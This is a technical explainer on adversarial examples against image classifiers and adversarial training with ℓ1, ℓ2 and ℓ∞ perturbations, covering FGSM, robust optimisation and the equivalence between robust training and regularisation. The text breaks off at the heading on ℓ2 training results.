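# Adversarial training with ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations: what it protects against and where the protection ends

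## Adversarial examples, norms and worst-case training

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on altered copies of the training images instead of the originals, choosing for each image the small change that most increases the model's error. The amount of protection depends on which changes count as small and how well the developer searches among them.

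### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a vector x with 784 entries, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white); a colour picture has three such numbers per pixel. Digital images often use 8 bits per number, which gives 256 levels spaced 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. A classifier is a function with adjustable parameters θ that maps the vector to one of k labels.

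Training uses a loss J(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong a classifier with parameters θ is on an image x whose true label is y. With the common cross-entropy loss, the network outputs a probability for every label, and J is minus the natural logarithm of the true label's probability. J is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The developer computes the derivative of J with respect to each parameter, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers J, and repeats this over many images.

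The same calculation can hold θ fixed and return the derivative of J with respect to each pixel. These derivatives form the input gradient g. A positive entry means that slightly brightening that pixel would raise the loss, and a negative entry means that slightly darkening it would. Most attacks on image classifiers start from g.

Researchers run most of their experiments on three public collections of images:

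- MNIST holds 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in grey-scale at 28 by 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, holds more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The discovery of 2013

Attackers were fooling classifiers before neural networks became standard. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists work from 2004 on altered e-mails that evade linear spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that deep image classifiers can also be fooled, and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar gradient-based method the same year. Szegedy and colleagues tested the assumption that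 a network which labels an image correctly will also label very similar images correctly, because a tiny change to a picture does not change what it shows.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation of smallest Euclidean length that makes a classifier assign a wrong label l to an image x, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Finding it exactly is too hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label l, and tuned the weight until the label flipped with little distortion. The method worked on every image they tried, in all the networks they studied. They altered randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, had labelled correctly, so that it labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

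Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do. On one MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units, adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.065 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while Gaussian noise more than four times as strong caused errors on only 4.3% of them. Almost every image has small harmful perturbations, but they lie in directions that random sampling rarely hits, so both attackers and defenders who want to train on them have to search for them.

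Adversarial examples can also fool networks other than the one they were made for. The team split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Perturbed test images that always fooled a network trained on the first half raised the error of a network trained on the second half to only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. When the team amplified the perturbations to a size of 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

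*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple reason why such small changes suffice. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who shifts each value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the sum by ε·m·n. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the change is 0.78 for an MNIST image but about 150 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, even though each value shifts by the same amount in both. Random shifts mostly cancel out because their expected effect on the sum is zero.

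### Three ways to measure a perturbation

Adding a perturbation δ to an image x gives the altered image x + δ. Calling δ small requires a norm, a function that measures the size of the whole vector as a single number. For example, a perturbation of a four-pixel image could be δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0.12).

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.03 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.19.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length: √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0 + 0.0144) = √0.0169 = 0.13.
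- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.12.

On four pixels the three numbers are close. On a whole image they come apart, as a few perturbations of a 784-pixel MNIST digit show:

| Perturbation | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Ten pixels change by 0.5 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.5 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the three changes, the faint change to every pixel is the smallest in the ℓ∞ norm and the largest in the other two norms. A radius is therefore meaningful only when its norm is specified.

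All perturbations whose norm is at most ε form the norm ball of radius ε. An ℓ∞ ball limits the change to each pixel separately, so the attacker can change every pixel by the full ε. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, note that a single gradient step in this ball changes every entry by the same amount. The result looks like faint grain over the whole picture. An ℓ1 ball limits the total change across all pixels. With a radius of 1, the attacker can turn one MNIST pixel from black to white, shift two pixels by half the range, or change all 784 pixels by 0.0013 each, which is a third of one 8-bit step and disappears on rounding. Concentrating the change on a few pixels usually does more damage, and the corresponding gradient step changes only the pixel or few pixels where the gradient is largest. Such a perturbation looks like a few strong specks. In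 an ℓ2 ball, the step is proportional to the gradient, so pixels with larger gradients change more. Some researchers also use ℓ0, the number of changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes.

The ℓ∞ ball became the usual choice in early work, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason for it. An 8-bit image has already lost all detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier's prediction should not change when every pixel changes by less than that. Their MNIST experiments used a far larger radius, 0.25, which this argument does not cover. They justified that radius separately, on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

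In both cases the norm is an imperfect proxy for human perception. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the ℓ∞ ball as one natural choice and call for fuller notions of visual similarity. More generally, a defence needs a perturbation set S, which contains the changes its designer assumes an attacker can make. The most common choice is a norm ball, restricted so that the altered pixels stay between 0 and 1. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the norm and the radius as part of the definition of robustness.

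### The worst case as a training objective

The idea of choosing a solution for the worst member of a set is older than deep learning. It comes from robust optimisation, the study of optimisation problems whose data are not known exactly. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) opens with PILOT4, a standard test problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Many of its coefficients look like measurements or forecasts, which are known to three or four digits at most. If the coefficients in one constraint are off by 0.1%, the computed optimal solution can miss the required value by up to 450%. Random errors of the same size broke the constraint half the time, with an average violation of 125%.

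The remedy is to define an uncertainty set containing all the data one considers possible and choose the solution with the best worst-case result over that set. For PILOT4 and the other problems in the same library, protection against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1%. Ben-Tal and colleagues trace the method in this form to a 1973 paper by A. L. Soyster, while Mądry and colleagues trace worst-case formulations to the statistician Abraham Wald.

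Shaham and colleagues carried the idea over to neural networks. The training images play the part of the uncertain data, the parameters θ are the decision, and the perturbation set S is the uncertainty set. Training then means solving

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ ∈ S of J(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ with their labels yᵢ. The inner part, the maximisation, holds the network fixed and looks for the perturbation of each image that raises the loss most. This is the attacker's problem. The outer part, the minimisation, adjusts θ to lower the loss on those perturbed images, each of which keeps its original label. In practice the two alternate. For every small batch of images the developer searches for bad perturbations, updates θ once, and searches again, because the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones for the new parameters.

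If the true inner maximum is small enough for an image, no permitted change can alter its classification. With cross-entropy, a worst-case loss below 0.69 guarantees this, because the true label then keeps more than half of the probability everywhere in S. The guarantee covers only images for which that maximum has been established, and performance on new images still has to be tested. There may also be no attainable θ that makes the worst-case loss small.

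Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, at least not during training, because the loss as a function of δ has many separate peaks. Developers therefore approximate it, either with a single step that treats the loss as linear (in the ℓ∞ ball this is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) or with many small steps that recompute the gradient each time (projected gradient descent, PGD). Any such search ends at a point whose loss is at most the true maximum, so training with a poor search minimizes an underestimate of the network's worst-case loss.

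### Attack access and robust accuracy

How well a defence holds up also depends on what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Such an attacker can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit images and read the answers. In a transferred attack, an attacker without white-box access to the target trains a substitute model, finds adversarial examples for it by white-box methods, and applies them to the target. The split-MNIST experiment of Szegedy and colleagues shows why this can work and how much strength the attack can lose in the transfer. Evaluators assume white-box access because it tests the worst case, although the assumption is often unrealistic. Security researchers call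 the combination of the perturbation set and the attacker's knowledge a threat model.

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack has altered each image with a perturbation from a stated set. The two can differ greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network (one whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums) that had a clean accuracy of about 99% on MNIST. Against FGSM with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, a network of this kind had a robust accuracy of 10.6%, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

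Measured robust accuracy can overestimate true robustness but not underestimate it, because an image counts as safe when the tested attack fails on it, and a better attack may still succeed. NIST describes a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, and cites one group that circumvented 13 published defences. A robust accuracy figure is close to meaningless unless the norm, radius and attack are reported with it, and a high score against transferred examples alone is weak evidence of robustness to a white-box attacker.

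### Two ways for protection to end

Suppose a developer trains an MNIST classifier against ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 0.1, and an attacker still fools it. Measuring the ℓ∞ norm of the attacker's perturbation shows whether the training failed within the radius it was meant to cover or the attack exceeded that radius.

If the classifier mislabels an image in which no pixel has moved by more than 0.1, the perturbation lies inside the training set of allowed perturbations, and the classifier has failed at the task it was meant to learn. One likely cause is that the search used in training missed such perturbations, so the classifier never learned to classify them correctly. A stronger search can find them and add them to training, which largely fixes the problem.

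If the attacker instead turns one pixel from black to white, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and lies far outside the set, even though its ℓ1 norm is also only 1 and a person would barely notice it. Even a perfect search would not help, because it only covers perturbations inside the set. Ben-Tal and colleagues include the same limit in their basic assumptions for robust optimisation, where the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences when, and only when, the data fall within the chosen set. They also describe an extension that limits how fast a solution may deteriorate outside the set. The min-max objective above has no such term, so any resistance a classifier shows beyond its set is a by-product of training.

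The developer can choose a larger set of perturbations, but there is a limit to its size. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, every MNIST image can be turned into the same uniform grey, since no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range. A classifier cannot correctly label the same grey image as both a 3 and a 7, so no classifier can be robust at that radius for every digit. The radius therefore has to be smaller than 0.5, and the set will then exclude some changes that a person would hardly notice.

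## The worst perturbation when the loss is treated as linear

The inner maximisation is hard for a deep network, but a smooth loss is close to linear over a short distance. The attacker can use a single gradient to compute, in closed form, the perturbation that maximises this linear approximation over a norm ball.

### Deriving the one-step attack

For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

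J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ

where g·δ multiplies each entry of the input gradient by the change to that pixel and adds up the products. Since J(x) does not depend on δ, the attacker only has to make g·δ as large as possible while keeping the norm of δ at or below ε.

Hölder's inequality limits how large g·δ can be. It states that g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q·‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, which pairs ℓ∞ with ℓ1 and ℓ2 with itself. The norm applied to g is the dual of the norm applied to δ, and it equals the largest value of g·δ over perturbations of norm 1. The gain can therefore never exceed ε times the dual norm of g, written ε‖g‖\*. For each of the three norms, one perturbation reaches this limit:

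- In the ℓ∞ ball, every pixel may change by ε, so the attacker moves each one by the full amount in the direction of its gradient. The perturbation is δ = ε·sign(g), and the gain is ε‖g‖₁.
- In the ℓ2 ball, g·δ is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so δ should point along the gradient. The perturbation is δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, and the gain is ε‖g‖₂.
- In the ℓ1 ball, each unit of change earns as much as the gradient of the pixel that receives it, so the whole budget goes to the pixel with the largest |g|, with the sign of its gradient. The gain is ε‖g‖∞.

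The ℓ∞ solution is FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Shaham and colleagues derived it from the first-order approximation and gave the ℓ1 and ℓ2 steps as further cases of the same rule.

Suppose an image has four pixels and the gradient of the loss with respect to them is g = (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0.1). The gradient's ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5.

| Ball | Radius | Best perturbation | Gain in linearised loss |
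|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 |
| ℓ2 | 0.2 | (0.167, −0.1, 0.033, 0.033) | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| ℓ1 | 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |

The gains increase down the table because the balls are nested. With four pixels, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.2, which lies inside the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.4. The ℓ1 attacker can make any change the others can, and can also change a single pixel by 0.4.

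### What the pixel limits change

The three formulas ignore the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. In the ℓ∞ ball, the attacker can take the step ε·sign(g) and clip any value that leaves this range. The result is still optimal for the linearised loss because the limit on one pixel does not depend on the others. In the ℓ2 ball, clipping a pixel leaves some of the permitted length unused, so the attacker scales up the changes to the remaining pixels until the perturbation reaches length ε again.

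The limits on pixel values matter most in the ℓ1 ball. If the first pixel of the example has the value 0.8, it can rise by only 0.2, which uses half the budget of 0.4. The other half should go to the second pixel, which has the next-largest gradient in absolute value. If that pixel starts at 0.2 or higher, the perturbation becomes (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0) and raises the linearized loss by 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16. Clipping the one-pixel step would raise it by only 0.10. In general, the attacker goes through the pixels from largest |g| to smallest, moving each as far as its range allows until the budget runs out. Some pixels can't move at all, such as a black background pixel that would have to get darker to raise the loss.

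Since no pixel can move by more than 1, an attacker must change at least ten pixels to use up an ℓ1 budget of 10. If pixel values were spread evenly over the range, each pixel could move by 0.5 on average, and the attacker would need about twenty. *Mind the box* (2021), a paper on ℓ1 attacks, proves that the number of pixels changed in the best step depends on both the gradient and the image. This partly justifies earlier ℓ1 attacks, whose designers had spread each step over several pixels only to save computing time.

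### Aiming at the nearest decision boundary

To cause a misclassification, an attacker only needs to make one wrong label score higher than the true one, which does not require maximising the loss. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) therefore linearise the network's class scores instead of its loss.

Let α_j be the probability the network assigns to label j, and H_j the gradient of that probability with respect to the pixels. To first order, a wrong label j draws level with the true label y when

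(H_j − H_y)·δ = α_y − α_j

The smallest perturbation that satisfies the equation has size a/‖d‖\*, where a = α_y − α_j, d = H_j − H_y, and ‖·‖\* is again the dual norm. This perturbation is a·sign(d)/‖d‖₁ in the ℓ∞ norm and a·d/‖d‖₂² in the ℓ2 norm. In the ℓ1 norm, it changes only the pixel with the largest |d|, by a/‖d‖∞ in the direction of that entry's sign. The attacker computes the perturbation for every wrong label j, keeps the smallest, and rescales it to the permitted radius.

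A less likely label can be nearer than the one with the second-highest probability. Suppose the true label has probability 0.6 and two others have 0.3 and 0.1, so the gaps are 0.3 and 0.5. If ‖d‖₁ is 1.5 for the first of these and 5 for the second, the ℓ∞ distances are 0.2 and 0.1, and the less likely label is nearer. With only two labels, the method moves in the same direction as the loss-based attack, because the probabilities sum to one and lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

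Huang and colleagues compared the attacks on normally trained MNIST networks, with every perturbation scaled to an ℓ2 length of 1.5. The table shows the networks' accuracy under each attack.

| Network | No attack | Sign of loss gradient | Loss gradient | Nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (convolutional) | 99.1% | 80.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 97.7% | 28.7% | 20.1% | 7.4% |

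Their nearest-boundary attack was the strongest on both networks, but by less than two points on LeNet. The sign step's poor result is weak evidence about FGSM, because the comparison used an ℓ2 limit and the sign step is optimal for an ℓ∞ limit. In the four-pixel example, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.2 raises the linearized loss by 0.12 along the gradient but by only 0.10 along its sign. Huang and colleagues used the loss gradient for training because the nearest-boundary attack needs a gradient for every label, which takes about ten times as much computation on MNIST.

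### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

One linear step is often enough to make networks without adversarial training misclassify images. On MNIST, FGSM with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99.9% for a shallow softmax classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels per digit. On CIFAR-10, FGSM raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87%.

Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had instead suspected that extreme nonlinearity fills the space around each image with tiny pockets of misclassified points. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train. A rectified linear unit, for example, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If a network's loss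 is nearly linear in the pixels, the earlier formula for a weighted sum applies. It gives a change of ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels n and equals ε‖w‖₁, the ℓ∞ gain for a linear function with weights w.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave two further pieces of evidence. When they moved a digit steadily along its FGSM direction, the network's scores (before conversion to probabilities) changed in nearly straight segments. The wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε, so the misclassified images form broad regions, at least along that direction. They also made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and tested two shallow models on them. When the linear softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points, the agreement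 with the maxout network was 54.3%. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant proportion of transferred mistakes, but not all of them.

The gain can grow more slowly than the number of pixels. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard architectures, before any training, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient grows as the square root of the number of inputs. For a single weighted sum, this happens because developers usually start training with random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√n, which keeps the size of the sum steady as n grows. Since m is then proportional to 1/√n, the product m·n grows as √n.

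### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the linear explanation is based only on the change w·δ and leaves out the score w·x. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image grows, both quantities grow in proportion to n, so their ratio, which determines whether the label flips, stays constant.

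They tested this with linear support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate two classes by the widest gap. One SVM distinguished 3s from 7s at the usual 28 by 28 pixels, and another did so with the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took perturbations of ℓ2 length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both amount to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the larger images were no easier to attack despite having fifty times as many pixels.

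Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 by 100 pixel image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the noise and weight the pixels in the right half equally. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to move an image to the decision boundary, and a person would also place that image between the two classes.

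Their alternative explanation is geometric. Real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values, so they hardly vary in some directions. A classifier can put a large weight on such a direction with almost no effect on its accuracy, because this adds nearly the same amount to its output for every image. The decision boundary then tilts until it runs close to the data, and a small step in that direction crosses it. Suppose the data are normally distributed with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, and the boundary tilts from 10% to 90% of a right angle. The classifier's label changes for only 0.2% of the data, but for an image one unit from the centre in the high-variance direction, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16. In their SVM experiments, the boundary tilted this way when the penalty on the weights during training was weak, and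 strengthening the penalty reduced the tilt.

Both explanations are compatible with the formula ε‖w‖\*, but they give different reasons why this gain is large compared with the score. The black-and-white example shows that linearity and many pixels are not enough to make it so. The enlarged digits are weaker evidence, because interpolation mostly copies existing detail, so the score grows along with the gain. In an untrained network the score does not grow with image size, so the square-root result does imply that larger images are more vulnerable in that case.

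Tanay and Griffin also note that perturbations that fool linear models on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, whereas those that fool deep networks on ImageNet look like faint noise. So the failure of a linear model on digits is limited evidence about why deep networks fail on photographs.

### Linear classifiers, where the attack is exact

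For a linear classifier, the one-step attack finds the true worst case, and worst-case training becomes ordinary training with a penalty. Two-class logistic regression is the simplest example. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the margin be y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is correct. The loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)).

A perturbation δ changes the margin by y·(w·δ). By the dual-norm argument, the worst perturbation of size ε lowers it by exactly ε‖w‖\*. The loss always rises as the margin falls, so this perturbation also maximises the loss. Leaving the pixel limits aside, worst-case training becomes

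min over w, b of Σᵢ log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖\* − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)))

‖w‖\* is the ℓ1 norm of the weights for ℓ∞ perturbations and the largest absolute weight for ℓ1 perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the ℓ∞ case, and Huang and colleagues derived the version for any norm. The formula no longer contains a maximisation, so a weak search for the worst perturbation can't be the reason for failure.

The four-pixel gradient could come from such a classifier. With w = (−1, 0.6, −0.2, −0.2), y = 1 and a margin of zero, the classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5. The loss is 0.693 and its input gradient is (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0.1). FGSM with radius 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.2 and raises the loss to 0.798. This gain of 0.105 is slightly more than the linear estimate of 0.10 because the loss curves upwards. No other perturbation in the ball raises the loss more, since the loss depends on the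 image only through one weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a logistic regression model that separated MNIST 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. At a radius of 0.25, the attack raised the error to 99%.

Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights to the training objective. The usual ℓ1 version adds λ‖w‖₁ to the total loss, where λ is a constant. In the robust objective, the penalty sits inside the logarithm, so it adds little to the loss for images the classifier already gets right with confidence. Lowering the margin by 0.2 adds 0.105 to the loss of an image whose margin is 0, but only 0.00001 to that of an image whose margin is 10.

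Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained maxout networks on FGSM perturbations of radius 0.25, whereas an ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, left more than 5% of the training images misclassified. One reason is that the ordinary penalty treats each unit as if it received its own worst perturbation, although a single perturbation usually can't be the worst for all of them.

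Huang and colleagues prove that the robust objective is still convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. When a linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly, ordinary logistic regression has no finite solution, because scaling up the weights always lowers the loss. Robust training has a finite solution if the gap between the classes is narrower than twice the perturbation radius, because the perturbed classes then overlap. If the gap is wider, the weights can still grow without limit, so robust training is a weaker regulariser than an ordinary penalty.

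### Support vector machines and the lasso

A penalty outside the loss also corresponds to a worst case, but for an attacker with a different budget. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an attacker who has a single budget c to divide among all the training images. The SVM's hinge loss is 1 minus the margin, or zero if the margin exceeds 1. When no linear boundary separates the training data, they prove that minimising the worst-case hinge loss is equivalent to minimising

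c‖w‖\* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

which is the objective of an SVM with a norm penalty. The proof relies on the fact that every boundary leaves at least one image on the wrong side. On that image, the hinge loss rises by exactly as much as the margin falls, so spending the whole budget there adds c‖w‖\*. Dividing the budget cannot do better, because the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls.

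Xu and colleagues consider a separate budget for each image too conservative as a model of noise, because it allows a total disturbance as large as c times the number of images. Separate budgets are appropriate for adversarial training, because someone who attacks a deployed classifier can alter every image to the full radius. A related theorem in the SVM paper compares robustness in the original space with robustness in the transformed space that nonlinear SVMs use. *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi, 2013) gives a counterexample to that theorem, but the counterexample does not affect the linear result.

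The lasso, which is linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, has a similar interpretation. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) lets the attacker disturb each feature separately across the whole data set. For images, a feature would be one pixel's values across all the training images. If the disturbance of feature i has an ℓ2 length of at most cᵢ, it can lengthen the vector of prediction errors by at most cᵢ|wᵢ|. When every disturbance points along the error vector, the increases add up to Σᵢ cᵢ|wᵢ|, a weighted ℓ1 penalty. Xu and colleagues use this to explain that the lasso discards features because a weight is nonzero only if its feature stays useful under every permitted disturbance. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

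The ℓ1 penalty in the lasso comes from bounding the perturbation of each feature separately in ℓ2 norm, whereas the one in robust logistic regression comes from ℓ∞ perturbations of each image.

When each example has its own perturbation budget, the penalty can still sit outside the loss for some losses. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) includes regression with absolute errors among these cases. The worst perturbation there raises every absolute error by ε‖w‖\*, whatever its original size, so the penalty is the same for every example. Logistic loss flattens out for confident correct predictions, so the same perturbation raises it less there and the penalty has to stay inside.

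### The approximate penalty in deep networks

In a deep network, the input gradient takes the place of the weight vector. Let gᵢ be the input gradient at training image xᵢ, and δᵢ the one-step perturbation of that image. Substituting the linear gain into the training objective gives

Σᵢ J(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ≈ Σᵢ [J(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + ε‖gᵢ‖\*]

One-step training therefore approximately penalises the dual norm of the input gradient. For ℓ∞ perturbations this is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and for ℓ1 perturbations it is the largest of those values. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* reports a one-to-one relationship between average gradient norms and measured vulnerability, which is experimental evidence that this quantity is relevant.

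The approximation is weaker than the exact result for linear classifiers. A linear classifier has the same weights everywhere, so a small ‖w‖\* limits the damage throughout the ball. A deep network's gradient varies with the input, and the penalty applies only to the gradient at the training image, so a network can have a small gradient there and still have a much higher loss elsewhere in the ball.

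## Training on one-step worst cases: procedure and results

One-step adversarial training replaces the true worst-case perturbation with the closed-form one for the linearised loss, and recomputes it every time the parameters change. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks this way in 2014, and two other groups derived the method from the min-max objective in 2015. Shaham and colleagues, one of those two groups, compared training with the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

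### The training loop

Algorithm 1 of Shaham and colleagues starts from initial parameters θ and repeats three steps until θ stops improving:

1. Take a small batch of training images and compute the input gradient g of each one.
2. Add to each image its one-step perturbation for the chosen norm.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels, and take one gradient step on θ to lower it.

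The procedure uses the original images only to compute the perturbations, not to update θ directly. Each batch needs two forward and backward passes instead of one, so Shaham and colleagues expect training to take about twice as long. On CIFAR-10, their networks needed about as many epochs as an ordinary network.

For example, the four-pixel logistic classifier with weights (−1, 0.6, −0.2, −0.2) and b = 0.2 has a margin of zero on the image (0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3) with label +1. FGSM with radius 0.1 turns the image into (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4) and raises the loss from 0.693 to 0.798. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the perturbed image changes the weights to about (−0.973, 0.628, −0.167, −0.178). Their ℓ1 norm falls from 2 to 1.945, and the worst-case loss for this image falls to 0.739. The same step on the original image would lower the norm only to 1.97 and the worst-case loss to 0.746. The perturbed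 image is brighter where the weights are negative and darker where the weight is positive, so a step on it leaves every weight closer to zero than a step on the original image does.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as a constant, although it depends on θ. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent cannot account for how the FGSM perturbation changes with the parameters. They also tried perturbations with a useful derivative, such as a scaled gradient, but these improved accuracy on clean images much less. Huang and colleagues prove that ignoring the dependence is correct if the perturbation is the true inner maximum, because under mild conditions the derivative of the worst-case loss with respect to θ then equals the derivative of the ordinary loss at the worst perturbed image. For a deep network, the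 one-step perturbation is only an approximate maximum, so this proof supports one-step training only as far as the linear approximation holds.

### Mixing in clean images

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a weighted average of the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version:

α·J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·J(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y)

They set α to 0.5 in all their experiments. This first guess worked well enough that they did not look for a better value. The mixture takes about as much computation as Algorithm 1, since the pass that computes g can also supply the parameter update for the clean image.

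To first order, the mixed loss is J + (1 − α)ε‖g‖₁. With α = 0.5, it penalises the gradient half as much as training only on perturbed images at the same radius. Shaham and colleagues call the mixed loss a special case of their algorithm, but the two objectives are identical only when α is zero.

Algorithm 1 also allows perturbation sets other than full norm balls. Shaham and colleagues consider an attacker who must stay on a smooth surface that contains the real images. For a small ℓ2 radius, the best linear step is the gradient projected onto the surface's tangent directions. They connect this to the manifold tangent classifier, an older method that penalises changes in a network's output along those directions. Restricting perturbations to the surface would exclude the directions in which images hardly vary, which is where Tanay and Griffin's boundary-tilting account places adversarial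 examples.

### Results for FGSM training

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. Adding FGSM examples to the training lowered the network's error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and its error was 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs with different random seeds, and four of the five runs had an error of 0.77%.

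Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the rule for ending training. Developers ordinarily stop when the error on a held-out set of clean images no longer falls. Goodfellow and colleagues instead used the error on adversarial versions of those images, because it was still changing after the clean error had levelled off. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the stopping rule. The result was the best published for networks that don't use the arrangement of the pixels, but it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier error rate of 0.79%.

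The effect on robustness was much larger. Against FGSM with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, robust accuracy rose from 10.6% to 82.1%. When the trained network made a mistake, its average confidence in the wrong label was still 81.4%.

Two control experiments indicate that this gain came from the direction of the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on images in which each pixel moved randomly up or down by 0.25, and another on images with uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25. Their accuracies against FGSM were 13.8% and 9.6%, hardly different from that of a network trained without noise. The random changes were as large as FGSM's in the first case, but they often left the loss unchanged or lowered it.

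Shaham and colleagues cite an early attempt that failed. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) found that feeding adversarial examples back into the training of music classifiers did not improve the classifiers' resistance to such examples.

### Results for ℓ2 training

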